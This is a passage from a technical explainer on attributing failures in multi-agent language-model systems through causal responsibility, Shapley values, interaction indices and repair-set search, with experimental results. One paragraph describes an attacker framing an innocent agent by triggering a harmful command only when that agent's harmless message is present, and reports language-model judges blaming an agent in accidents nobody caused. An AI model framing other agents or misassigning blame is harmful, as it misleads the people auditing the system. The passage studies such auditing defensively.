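Under the 2005 definition, each vote for the winner is a cause of the win, whether the result is 11–0 or 6–5. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the vote decisive. At 6–5 no other change is needed, so each winning vote has degree 1. At 11–0 five other voters would have to switch first, so each vote has degree 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

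If four of five votes are wrong, correcting one leaves three wrong votes, each of which is then decisive. So k = 1, and each of the four wrong votes has degree 1/2.

| Wrong votes out of five | k | Degree of each wrong vote | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

Unlike the removal effects, these degrees do not drop to 0 when a fourth vote is wrong. But they are not shares of the failure, because each measures how far one vote was from being decisive, and the imagined changes differ from vote to vote. They are easy to mistake for shares in the overdetermined census failure, where the two degrees of 1/2 happen to add up to 1. Dividing a failure into shares that always sum to the total requires a different rule, such as the Shapley value. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also warns that the degree does not behave like a probability, even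 though it lies between 0 and 1. For example, correcting only one vote with a degree of 1/2 would prevent none of these failures, rather than half of them.

According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), degrees of responsibility agree qualitatively with how people allocate responsibility. But they leave out what an agent knew. To account for this, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible before acting. In their example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. Similarly, a solver whose brief didn't mention the year might bear full responsibility for a wrong total but little blame.

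Halpern suggests using blame where causation alone gives an awkward answer. Suppose one company dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river and another dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only the first company is a cause, since the second company's dumping made no difference. The law would typically hold the second company responsible too. The second company can receive some blame if it did not know how much the first would dump.

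### Why exact answers are hard to compute

Even with a complete model, finding causes can take a long time. Under the 2015 definition, one has to find a set of variables to hold fixed, and the number of possible sets doubles with each variable. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a cause with several members, one must also rule out every smaller subset of those members. The 2005 definition is even harder to apply because each imagined change must also pass a test over many subsets. One can compute a degree of responsibility by repeatedly halving the range of possible values for k. This takes few rounds, but each round requires solving one of these hard problems.

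### Audita

Du and Chen apply these ideas in Audita, a system for auditing teams of agents that may control robots. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and declares the effect it intends. After a failure, Audita first checks whether each command's declared effect actually occurred and contributed to the outcome. If someone had locked a robot's motor before a dangerous command arrived, the command would have had no effect, so Audita would drop it before testing alternatives. The same check rules out backup causes like Billy's throw.

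Audita then searches the remaining messages for minimal causes under the 2015 definition. If a cause X requires holding the set W fixed, its degree is 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| and |W| are the numbers of members in X and W. Each agent receives the highest degree of any cause that includes one of its messages. In the vote, each cause has two members and nothing needs to be held fixed, so the degree is again 1/2. This formula agrees with Chockler and Halpern's whenever adding faults never helps, but the two can differ otherwise. For Suzy's throw, holding Billy's miss fixed adds 1 to the denominator and gives 1/2, whereas Chockler and Halpern's formula gives 1 because nothing had to change.

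Next, Audita replays the run with the proposed cause changed, usually by deleting messages. If the proposed cause is a command an agent failed to send, the replay inserts it. Audita reports the cause only if the risk of failure falls by a set margin. Exact replay requires fixed model weights, random seeds and tools. Replays must also run one at a time, because processing several together slightly changes the arithmetic. For models hosted by an outside provider, Audita repeats the replay and reports a confidence interval.

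Audita treats an agent as culpable only if it was a cause and also broke a declared duty, for example if an aggregator did not combine its inputs by the agreed rule. Without the second condition, an attacker could frame another agent by sending a harmful command only when a harmless message from that agent is present, which makes the victim's message a but-for cause. In 600 simulated incidents with attacks of this general kind, the victim always had degree 1 as a cause, but Audita never classified it as culpable.

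Du and Chen tested Audita on a pipeline with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier, all running on language models. The pipeline solved mathematics problems from the public GSM8K collection, with planted faults. In 138 of the 145 failures they analysed, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible. The paper gives a range of 95 to 98% across three sets of runs, but the counts for one set, 43 of 47, come to 91%. These failures are conjunctive because the aggregator would have prevented the wrong answer if it had followed its rule. The high rate therefore depends on the aggregator having that duty.

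The main measure is responsibility error, the total difference between the reported and reference degrees of responsibility. A language-model judge had an error of 0.589, single-step removal 0.408 and Shapley values 0.223. Audita's error was 0.159 without access to the correct answers. Without the duty condition, its error was 0.408, the same as for single-step removal, so its whole advantage over removal in this test came from the duties, which the reference degrees also take into account. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita, 0.041 against 0.111.

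The second test, CulpaBench, uses planted causes in a deterministic simulation of a factory with several robots. The table gives the responsibility error over 300 cases of each kind.

| Method | Two sufficient commands | Second command had no effect | Dangerous command stopped in time | Missing halt command | Error passed down a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
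| Audita without duties | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Single-step removal | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.095 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| Language-model judge, whole log | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The first column shows the overdetermined failure, in which each command should receive 1/2. The first two kinds of case have identical message logs and differ only in whether the second command affected the robot, so a judge that reads only the messages can't distinguish them. In another 300 accidents that no agent had caused, Audita assigned no blame, while the language-model judges named an agent every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE".

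Audita's perfect scores show that it computes its chosen definition correctly, since separate code calculated the reference degrees from the same definition, but they don't show that the definition or the duties are right. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, who was found culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. The overdetermined cases come from legal and philosophical examples. The 42 public accident records behind the benchmark include no overdetermined cases, and every recorded accident with several failures was conjunctive.

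Audita needs to replay runs, which the fixed logs of Who&When don't allow. Using only the logs, a reduced version named the right agent in 40.8% of those runs, compared with 41.3 to 51.1% for ordinary judges using the same model.

The exact search is also limited to small incidents. In the simulated factory, it took 0.92 seconds with 8 interacting candidate messages, 15 seconds with 12 and 62 seconds with 14. The time roughly doubled with each additional candidate, and at that rate 20 candidates would take more than an hour.

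## How does the Shapley value divide a failure among steps, and what does it hide?

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's gains among its members. In failure attribution, the steps take the place of the members, and the quantity to divide is v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all steps under test. This quantity is how much the recorded steps together raise the probability of failure. Unlike removal effects and degrees of responsibility, the steps' Shapley shares always add up to this total.

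To calculate the shares, start with every step corrected or redrawn, then put the recorded steps back one at a time. Each step receives the change in v that occurs when it returns. This change depends on which steps are already back, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. For step i among n steps, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of steps that does not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the steps in S return before i. The second is the change that i then makes.

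With two faults there are only two orders.

| Order of return | Conjunctive: A, B | Overdetermined: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B, then A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Average | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the conjunctive failure, both faults are needed, so the one added back second gets full credit. In the overdetermined failure, either fault is enough, so the one added back first gets full credit. Averaged over the two orders, each fault's Shapley value is 1/2 in both failures.

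For two faults, each fault's Shapley value is the average of the effect of adding it to a clean run and the effect of removing it from the failed run. In both kinds of joint failure, one of these effects is 1 and the other is 0, so each fault scores 1/2. This corrects the double count and the misleading zeros of single-step removal, but it also hides whether the failure needed both faults or either one was enough.

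A developer therefore can't read a value of 1/2 as the fraction of failures that a repair would prevent. Repairing one of the two faults prevents the failure if it is conjunctive, but not if it is overdetermined. In Sharma's payment example, each fault's share was $14, but repairing either one would have saved the full $28. If either fault alone could have caused the loss, each share would still be $14, but repairing only one would save nothing.

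The reading is correct in a third case. Suppose two solvers are both wrong and an aggregator quotes one of them at random. Then v({A}) and v({B}) are both 1/2, and the Shapley values are again 1/2 each. Repairing one solver prevents half of the failures.

### Four properties

As Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, explain, the Shapley value is the only rule with all of these properties:

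- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two steps that have the same effect in every context receive the same value.
- Dummy: a step that never changes v receives 0.
- Linearity: if we add two measures of failure together, each step's value is the sum of its values under the two measures.

Efficiency makes the Shapley values add up to only the part of the failure that the tested steps account for. In the first census example, only solver A was wrong and the aggregator made its own error in one run out of ten. Solver A's report receives 0.9 and solver B's receives 0. The remaining 0.1 is v(∅), the failure rate after both reports are corrected.

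Symmetry and efficiency alone determine the Shapley values for both kinds of joint failure. In each, A and B are interchangeable and the total is 1, so A and B each receive 1/2. Any other rule that gives one number per step and has these two properties would produce the same values, so it couldn't distinguish the two kinds either.

### A test with known answers

Ten steps can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so listing every order soon becomes impractical. *Causal Agent Replay* instead samples random orders and pairs each with its reverse, so that a step that comes early in one comes late in the other. For each set S formed by adding steps in these orders, it holds the steps in S at their recorded actions, resamples the others and estimates v(S) from several rollouts.

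The method makes new estimates for every order. If it reused the old ones, the same differences would recur exactly, and the confidence intervals would be too narrow. It also avoids the common shortcut of stopping partway through an order, because stopping early could skip a decisive late step.

The paper tests the method on the synthetic program described earlier, where the failure needs both of two bad steps. The estimated Shapley values are 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about 0 for a third. They sum to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

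The paper doesn't give the exact value for each step, but we can derive it from the effects calculated earlier with q = 0.3, the probability that a redrawn step goes wrong.

| Order of return | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, then step 2 | 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

Both estimates are within about 0.02 of this value. The accurate sum doesn't show that the shares are right, because the changes within each order normally add up to v(N) − v(∅) however they are divided among the steps.

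The paper reports no such test for an overdetermined failure. With the same q, a run with both steps redrawn would still fail with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so each step would get half of the remaining 0.49, or 0.245. This is lower than 0.455, but it doesn't identify the kind of failure, because a conjunctive failure would also give each step 0.245 if redrawn steps went wrong about 71% of the time.

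### Measuring how two steps interact

To distinguish the two kinds, we need a number for the pair. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give the standard definition of how much two steps i and j interact when the steps in T are already present:

Δ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

If Δ is positive, each step has a larger effect when the other is present. If it is negative, each has a smaller effect. With only two faults, T is empty and there is just one value to calculate:

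| Failure | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 | +1 |
| Overdetermined | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −1 |
| Aggregator quotes one solver at random | 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic program with q = 0.3 | 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.09 | +0.49 |

With more than two steps, Δ can differ from one context to another. The pairwise Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of Δ over every set T that contains neither step. A set of size |T| has weight |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!, which gives each size of T the same total weight.

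Dhamdhere and colleagues also describe the index in a way that is easier to interpret, as solver A's Shapley value when solver B's fault is always present minus A's Shapley value when B's fault is always repaired. This difference is 1 − 0 = 1 in the conjunctive failure and 0 − 1 = −1 in the overdetermined one.

The individual Shapley values already add up to the total, so adding the index to them as another share of the failure would count too much or too little. Tsai and colleagues point out that the four properties no longer determine a single measure once pairs also receive values, and researchers have proposed several alternatives. Dhamdhere and colleagues propose the Shapley-Taylor index, which does add up to the total. For pairs, it gives each step its effect on a clean run and assigns the rest to the pairs. A conjunctive pair then has 0 for each fault and 1 for the pair, and an overdetermined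 pair has 1 for each fault and −1 for the pair. Faith-Shap, which Tsai and colleagues introduce, instead uses the values whose sums come closest to v across all sets of steps.

### Four wrong votes, and no interacting pairs

The pairwise index fails in the vote where four of five solvers are wrong and the wrong answer needs three votes. If we put the wrong votes back one at a time, the third creates the wrong majority. Each of the four votes comes third in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4. These values are more useful than the removal effects, which were all 0.

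The pairwise index, however, is 0 for every pair. If vote 1 is always wrong, the wrong answer requires two of the other three votes to be wrong, and each of those three votes has a Shapley value of 1/3. If vote 1 is always corrected, the wrong answer requires all three to be wrong, and each again has a value of 1/3, so the difference is 0.

The votes interact even though this index is zero. For votes 1 and 2, Δ is 0 when neither of the other two is wrong, +1 when exactly one is wrong and −1 when both are. The positive and negative contexts have equal total weight, so they cancel. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives the same result for majority functions in general and warns that the index can mislead even in simple cases. A developer who searched only for pairs with a nonzero index would find no joint cause here, although correcting any two of the four votes prevents the failure.

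Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi, do reveal the joint cause. The dividend of a set is the part of its effect that its smaller subsets do not explain:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

Each single wrong vote and each pair has a dividend of 0, because neither is enough to cause the failure. Each set of three has a dividend of 1. When all four votes are wrong, the four sets of three contribute 4 in total, but the probability of failure is only 1, so the full set has a dividend of −3.

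Each row of the next table has four wrong votes, but the number needed to cause the failure differs. The first row is fully overdetermined, the last is fully conjunctive, and the middle two are threshold failures.

| Wrong votes needed | Shapley value of each vote | Interaction index of each pair | Dividend of one vote | Dividend of a pair | Dividend of three | Dividend of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
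| 1 | 1/4 | −1/3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row. The pairwise index separates the two extremes but not the two threshold failures. Only the dividends distinguish all four rows. The smallest sets with a nonzero dividend are the smallest sufficient sets of the NESS test whenever v is always 0 or 1 and adding a fault never helps.

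Dividing each dividend equally among the members of its set gives the Shapley values. Each vote belongs to three sets of three and to the full set, so it receives 3 × 1/3 − 3/4 = 1/4.

Other pairwise measures give different answers for the threshold failures. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every context T equally, so it is −1/4 when the failure needs two votes and +1/4 when it needs three. (The general formula printed in *High Dimensional Model Explanations* has the wrong sign in the second case.) The Banzhaf index is also −1/4 when one vote is enough and +1/4 when all four are necessary. The Shapley-Taylor index is 1/6 for each pair whether the failure needs two, three or four votes. Both indices show that the votes interact, but not how many votes the failure needs.

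Dividends avoid this ambiguity because they contain the same information as the full list of values of v. They are therefore no shorter than that list. With real agents they are also noisy, because the dividend of a set of four steps combines 16 estimates, each with its own error.

### Five components of an agent

When an agent has only a few components, researchers can test every combination of them. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested single agents without planted faults, using every subset of five components: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is a block of instructions in the agent's prompt, so the Shapley values measure the contributions of parts of the design, not steps in a run.

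The main experiment ran all 32 combinations on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and the score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. GSM8K contains mathematics problems. Since Liu measures success, a positive Shapley value here means the component helps.

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
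| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Reflection's Shapley value on HotpotQA is close to zero, but this average hides effects in opposite directions. Adding reflection to an agent with only tool use lowered the score by 0.072, while adding it to an agent with tool use, planning and structured reasoning raised the score by 0.107.

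The value for tool use has a different problem, which is that the tool instructions also tell the agent how to submit its answer. Agents without them therefore lack part of what they need to score at all. Liu acknowledges that the value reflects access to these submission instructions as well as the usefulness of the tools.

Liu also tested whether components have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. If they do, a component never helps a larger set more than it helps a smaller set contained in it, so no pair has a positive interaction in any context. Of the 325 comparisons that five components allow, 183 (56.3%) violated this rule.

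This does not show that joint effects are common. If the components acted independently and the scores were noisy, about half of the comparisons would still violate diminishing returns. The confidence interval for the violation rate runs from 43 to 66%, and Liu does not claim that the rate differs from chance. Liu instead cites the median ratio between the gains being compared, which is 0.52 (0.23 to 0.71), where diminishing returns would require at least 1. But a model that adds up the components' separate effects explains 91.6% of the variation in the HotpotQA scores, and adding pairwise interactions makes its predictions for held-out combinations worse.

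The largest joint effect involved tool use, structured reasoning and reflection on HotpotQA. Their Harsanyi dividend was +0.175 in a run with one random seed, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu calls the finding exploratory. In that run, reasoning and reflection had an interaction of +0.126 when tool use was present. The interaction is only +0.045 when calculated from ten-seed averages for the same four combinations.

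Liu concludes that adding components one at a time is unreliable, and says that on GSM8K this search stops at tool use alone because every addition lowers accuracy. But in the paper's own results, adding reflection to tool use raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%, the best result of all.

### Shapley values from a fixed log

Who&When contains only logs, so researchers who use it must estimate v without running the systems. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines Shapley values for agents with a method that infers a causal graph from the log. Removing only the Shapley values lowered step accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs from 36.2% to 24.5%, and agent accuracy from 48.5% to 42.1%.

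The Shapley part improved the predictions, although the size of the gain is uncertain. Ma and colleagues set aside a tenth of the benchmark for testing. If the scores come from that tenth, they are based on only about 13 algorithm-generated runs, and each run can change the score by nearly 8 percentage points. The results are averages over five repetitions, but these add no new failures.

It is also unclear what the Shapley values mean. A failed log gives v for only one set, the one in which every agent acted as recorded. For every other set, v must come from a model or an assumption, and the main text does not explain how Ma and colleagues obtain it. Comparing the same team across many runs would not help with these logs, because each algorithm-generated run comes from a different system. The Shapley values may be useful features for a predictor without measuring what would have happened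 if some agents had acted differently.

The method also mishandles overdetermined failures, because it scores each agent by multiplying its Shapley value by the estimated improvement from repairing that agent alone. If solvers A and B both report old figures, repairing only one brings no improvement, so both scores would likely be 0. This is the same error that single-step removal makes and that the Shapley value had corrected.

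Ma and colleagues did rerun systems in a separate test on 50 failures. Repairs guided by their method raised the success rate from 15.4% to 37.8%, compared with 18.3% for random repairs. This supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show that the Shapley values were correct or necessary.

### Combinations that never occur

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object to calculating values from hypothetical combinations at all. Agents work in order and respond to one another, so a set of agents or steps doesn't fully describe a run. Rerunning the system is also expensive, and it can change the later messages, which makes the results unstable.

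In the original census example, the planner's brief omits the year, and solver A reports a figure from 2010. To calculate Shapley values, we need v for the set that contains only solver A's report. In that combination, the brief asks for 2020 but solver A still reports the 2010 figure, which would rarely happen in the real system.

The result then depends on how we change the steps outside the set. If we correct them, the report alone determines whether the total is right, so it receives a value of 1 and the brief receives 0. Suppose instead that we redraw them, and that a redrawn brief always names the year, which leads solver A to the right figure. Suppose also that without the year, solver A reports the old figure in nine redraws out of ten. The brief then receives 0.45 and the report 0.55.

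| Intervention and orders | Brief | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, average over both orders | 0 | 1 |
| Redraw, average over both orders | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Redraw, only the order in which the brief comes first | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The last row follows the order of the real workflow, so it avoids the unlikely combination. It matches the intuition that the brief led to the error, but it no longer divides joint failures evenly. If the failure needs both solver A's old figure and the aggregator's skipped check, the aggregator receives 1 and solver A receives 0. If either solver A or solver B alone is enough to cause the failure and A's report comes first, A receives 1 and B receives 0.

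One reply to the objection is that every causal test, including single-step removal, needs a run that did not happen. A developer planning a repair also wants to know how the system would behave in situations that have not yet occurred. The objection is therefore stronger against unrealistic combinations of steps than against hypothetical ones in general.

Jiang and colleagues propose to avoid reruns by calculating their Semantic Shapley Value from a single recorded run. They use a rubric that lists the items for which an answer can gain or lose points. For each item, a language model traces which earlier statements supported it and which agents produced them. The method then finds the minimal groups of agents that were enough to support the item and applies the Shapley formula to those groups. In one example, a diagnosis worth 10 points is supported by agents A and B together or by agent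 C alone. A and B each receive 5/3 points, and C receives 20/3.

This method also uses hypothetical combinations. Claiming that C alone was enough assumes that the diagnosis would have survived without A and B, but a language model infers this from the text instead of testing it. Jiang and colleagues prove that their value equals the ordinary Shapley value if each point depends only on which agents take part, the run shows all the relevant support, and neither order nor later text changes the result.

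They tested this on 50 medical questions, using three language-model agents that worked independently so that these conditions would hold. For comparison, they calculated exact Shapley values by scoring the answers of every group of agents. Their method ranked the agents much as the exact values did, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time and 0.48 for a language-model judge. It needed one seventh of the calls to language models. But the reference values came from the kind of hypothetical groups that the paper criticises, and independent agents are the easiest case for both approaches.

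The method can also miss joint causes. One rubric deducted 9 points if the answer did not clearly oppose an unproven treatment. Each agent's answer failed this test on its own, so the penalty was overdetermined and each agent's exact Shapley value was −3. The method detected only agent B's hesitant wording and attributed all 9 points to it. In another case, two agents each gave a diagnosis worth 7 points, but the method credited only one.

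Jiang and colleagues had no exact values to compare against for workflows in which the agents depend on one another, so they damaged each agent's output and checked whether the score dropped most for the agents with high values. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for medium and strong damage and 0.61 for weak damage. In the exceptions they found, an agent contributed little content but had enough control over the workflow to ruin the result when it failed.

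They also used replay to check the links that the language model had found. When they removed the statements that supposedly supported a later statement, the later one disappeared often enough to confirm 149 of 160 links. They note that this shows most of the proposed links were real, but not that the model had found all of them.

Some relevant links cannot appear in the record of a run. In the earlier case, the aggregator makes the same error as solver A even when solver A's report is deleted. Solver A gets a share of the failure based on the recorded run, and only a replay would show that deleting its report does not change the outcome.

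## How can one find the smallest sets of steps to repair?

A failure can have several minimal repair sets, and Li and colleagues call the complete list its minimal repair family. "Minimal" means every step in the set is necessary, so the sets in one family can differ in size. Suppose correcting step 1 rescues a run, and so does correcting steps 2 and 3 together, but neither 2 nor 3 is enough alone. The family is then {{1}, {2, 3}}.

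With two faults A and B, the family of smallest repair sets depends on how the faults combine. In a conjunctive failure, repairing either fault is enough, so the family is {{A}, {B}} and the developer can choose the easier repair. In an overdetermined failure, both repairs are necessary, so the family is {{A, B}}.

A ranking by Shapley value does not show this difference. If a developer repairs only the top-ranked step, the overdetermined failure will remain. Always repairing the top two steps means making an unnecessary repair when the failure is conjunctive.

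For a set R of repaired steps, Li and colleagues replay the run r times. They set h(R) = 1 if at least a fraction θ of the replays succeed, and h(R) = 0 otherwise. In the notation used so far, the fraction of successes estimates 1 − v(N \ R), where N \ R contains the steps left as recorded. The family of repairs with at most q steps is

F = { R : 1 ≤ |R| ≤ q, h(R) = 1, and h(T) = 0 for every smaller set T contained in R }.

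A single failure can have many minimal repair sets. If nine solvers vote and all nine are wrong, correcting any five produces a correct majority, which gives 126 minimal repair sets. Testing every combination of steps soon becomes impractical, since 20 steps have more than a million subsets. Search methods therefore either start with small repairs and work up, or start with a large repair and shrink it.

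### Testing small repairs first

Graph-Constrained Joint Replay (GCJR), which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, tries small repairs first. It needs a correct replacement for every step it might repair, and a graph with an arrow from each step to the later steps that depend on it.

Take the overdetermined census failure, and add a progress note that the planner writes for the user and that no agent reads. The candidates for repair are the planner's brief, the two solvers' reports and the note. GCJR proceeds as follows:

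1. It follows the arrows backwards from the failed answer and keeps only the steps it reaches. No arrow leads from the note to the answer, so the note drops out.
2. It lists the repairs to test. Each remaining step is a candidate by itself. Two steps form a candidate pair only if they come from different agents, neither influences the other, and both lead to a later step that combines at least two inputs. The two reports qualify because they meet at the aggregator. The brief cannot form a pair with either report, because both reports depend on it.
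3. It replays the run without repairs to confirm that it fails, and then with each single repair. Every single repair that succeeds joins the family.
4. It replays the remaining pairs, but skips any pair that contains a successful single repair, because such a pair cannot be minimal.

If each test takes one replay, this takes five replays: one without repairs, three with single repairs and one with the pair. Testing every single step and every pair among the four candidates would take 11, including the replay without repairs.

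In a purely conjunctive failure, step 3 finds every minimal repair set. Pairs matter for overdetermined failures and some threshold failures. When four of five votes are wrong, every pair of wrong votes meets the conditions, so GCJR finds all six minimal repair sets in 16 replays. When all five votes are wrong, every minimal repair set has three members, and GCJR finds none of them.

Li and colleagues show that, for fixed replay outcomes, GCJR returns exactly the minimal repairs among the single steps and pairs that the graph allows. It finds every minimal repair of one or two steps only if the graph rules none of them out. The graph must therefore contain every path of influence that matters to the outcome, and every necessary pair must meet the conditions in step 2.

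### Two experiments with planted faults

The first experiment uses 120 simulated workflows with no language model. Agent A passes work to agents B and C, and agent D combines their results. The agents perform integer operations, and each workflow has 6 to 14 candidate steps, including irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues planted faults of four types, with 30 workflows each:

- one fault
- two parallel faults that both need repair, which makes the failure overdetermined (the paper's "Joint-AND", named after the repairs)
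- two parallel faults of which either repair is enough, which makes the failure conjunctive
- two faults that both need repair, one of which comes before the other

GCJR's rules exclude the pairs in the last group, so the main results cover the other 90 workflows. The table gives the share of workflows in which each method returned the exact family. The exhaustive search tests each step alone and every pair of steps. Its results are the reference answers, so it is correct by definition.

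| Method | Overdetermined | All three types | Mean replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 100% | 100% | 56.3 |
| GCJR | 100% | 100% | 25.3 |
| Single steps only | 0% | 66.7% | 10.7 |
| Single steps and pairs close together in the log | 10% | 70% | 14.4 |
| Two highest exact Shapley values | 100% | 33.3% | 3,285.3 |

GCJR used 55% fewer replays. Testing only single steps found every family with single repairs and none of those with pairs. The Shapley method always returned two steps that together repaired the run, but these matched the exact family only when both repairs were necessary. In the other two groups, it included a step that did not need repair.

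The second experiment used a real but very small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A planner, two solvers and an aggregator worked on 24 arithmetic problems, eight for each of the first three types. A calculator gave the solvers correct results, and the researchers then corrupted the number that one or both solvers sent. A repair restored the original message and reran only the aggregator. The candidates for repair were the two solvers' messages and an irrelevant audit entry.

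GCJR found the exact family in all 24 cases, using an average of 10 model calls, compared with 21 for exhaustive search. Single-step replay found none of the overdetermined families. A language model that read the failed log once also found none of them, and it got only a third of all cases right.

This pilot was an easy test of the search. With three candidates, exhaustive search has seven sets to test, including the empty one, and replaying each three times takes 21 calls. GCJR drops the audit entry, which leaves two single repairs and at most one pair. It needs 12 calls for an overdetermined failure and 9 for either of the other types, for an average of 10. In both experiments, the planted pairs were where GCJR searches, on parallel branches that meet later. The results show that the graph can save replays without losing answers when it is correct and the faults fit this pattern, but neither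 experiment measures how often real failures fit it.

### What the graph can hide

GCJR returned no repair on the 30 workflows where one fault came before the other. This is better than returning a wrong repair, but failures with two faults in sequence are easy to imagine. Suppose the planner's brief names the wrong second town, and solver A separately reports an old figure for the first. Correcting only the brief leaves the old figure if solver A makes the same mistake again, and correcting only solver A's report leaves the wrong town. Both repairs are needed, but GCJR never tests them together because solver A's report depends on the brief. It also never pairs two mistakes by the same agent.

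An empty result can therefore mean that the repair needs three or more steps, that one fault precedes another, or that one agent made both mistakes. The developer needs further tests to tell which applies.

The graph may also be wrong. When Li and colleagues hid a random 10% of the arrows from the method, the share of families it recovered exactly fell from 1.000 to 0.552. At least one true repair set remained fully visible in 73.3% of the cases, but one missing arrow can remove another set. For example, if the arrow from solver A's report to the aggregator is missing, GCJR may discard the report as irrelevant. In a real system, the message log might not show an influence that passes through a shared file.

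Extra arrows can also cause problems. In a group chat where every agent reads all earlier messages, one could draw an arrow from each message to every later one. No two messages would then be independent, so GCJR would test no pairs. To use GCJR there, a developer would have to work out which messages each agent relied on.

GCJR also doesn't write the repairs. In both experiments, the correct messages came from the uncorrupted runs. A developer with only a failed run would have to write each replacement, and a failed replay could then mean either that the step was irrelevant or that the replacement was poor.

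### Starting with a large repair and shrinking it

Delta debugging works in the opposite direction. Zeller developed it after a new release of the debugger GDB, which differed from the previous one in 178,000 lines, stopped working with his graphical interface (*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, 1999). Delta debugging automatically tests combinations of such changes until it has a small set that still makes the program fail.

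*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) applied the idea to program inputs. In one example, printing an 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser. After 57 tests, delta debugging had reduced the page to a single line containing the tag for a selection menu. The page had several of these tags, and one was enough to crash the browser. The crash was therefore probably overdetermined, in which case deleting only the one tag that delta debugging found would not have prevented it.

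We can find a repair by applying the same procedure to corrections instead of faults. We correct every step, which should make the run succeed, and then drop corrections as long as the run still succeeds. This can find a set of five necessary repairs without testing all smaller combinations, and it needs no dependency graph.

Suppose a run has eight steps, and steps 3 and 6 each contain an error that is enough to make the run fail. The failure is overdetermined, so a replay succeeds only if we correct both steps. Delta debugging divides the corrections into parts and tests each part alone, then drops one part at a time and tests the rest. If none of these replays succeeds, it divides the corrections into smaller parts.

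| Corrections tested | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} | both fail | divide into four parts |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} | all fail | try dropping one part |
| {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8} | succeeds | drop 1 and 2 |
| {3, 4, 7, 8} | fails | keep 5 and 6 for now |
| {3, 4, 5, 6} | succeeds | drop 7 and 8 |
| {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} | all fail | try dropping one step |
| {4, 5, 6} | fails | keep 3 |
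| {3, 5, 6} | succeeds | drop 4 |
| {3, 6} | succeeds | drop 5 |

This takes 16 tests, not counting repetitions or the two runs that confirm failure with no corrections and success with all of them. The search ends there because earlier tests ruled out {3} and {6} alone. Zeller and Hildebrandt's own example takes 19 tests to find three necessary changes among eight.

QuickXplain, from Junker's *QUICKXPLAIN* (2004), needs only eight tests for the same problem. Junker designed it for problems with conflicting requirements, such as configuring a product when a customer's wishes cannot all be met. QuickXplain keeps the first half of the corrections in place while it searches the second half for those that are still necessary. Then it keeps only those necessary corrections in place and searches the first half the same way.

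| Corrections tested | Result | What follows |
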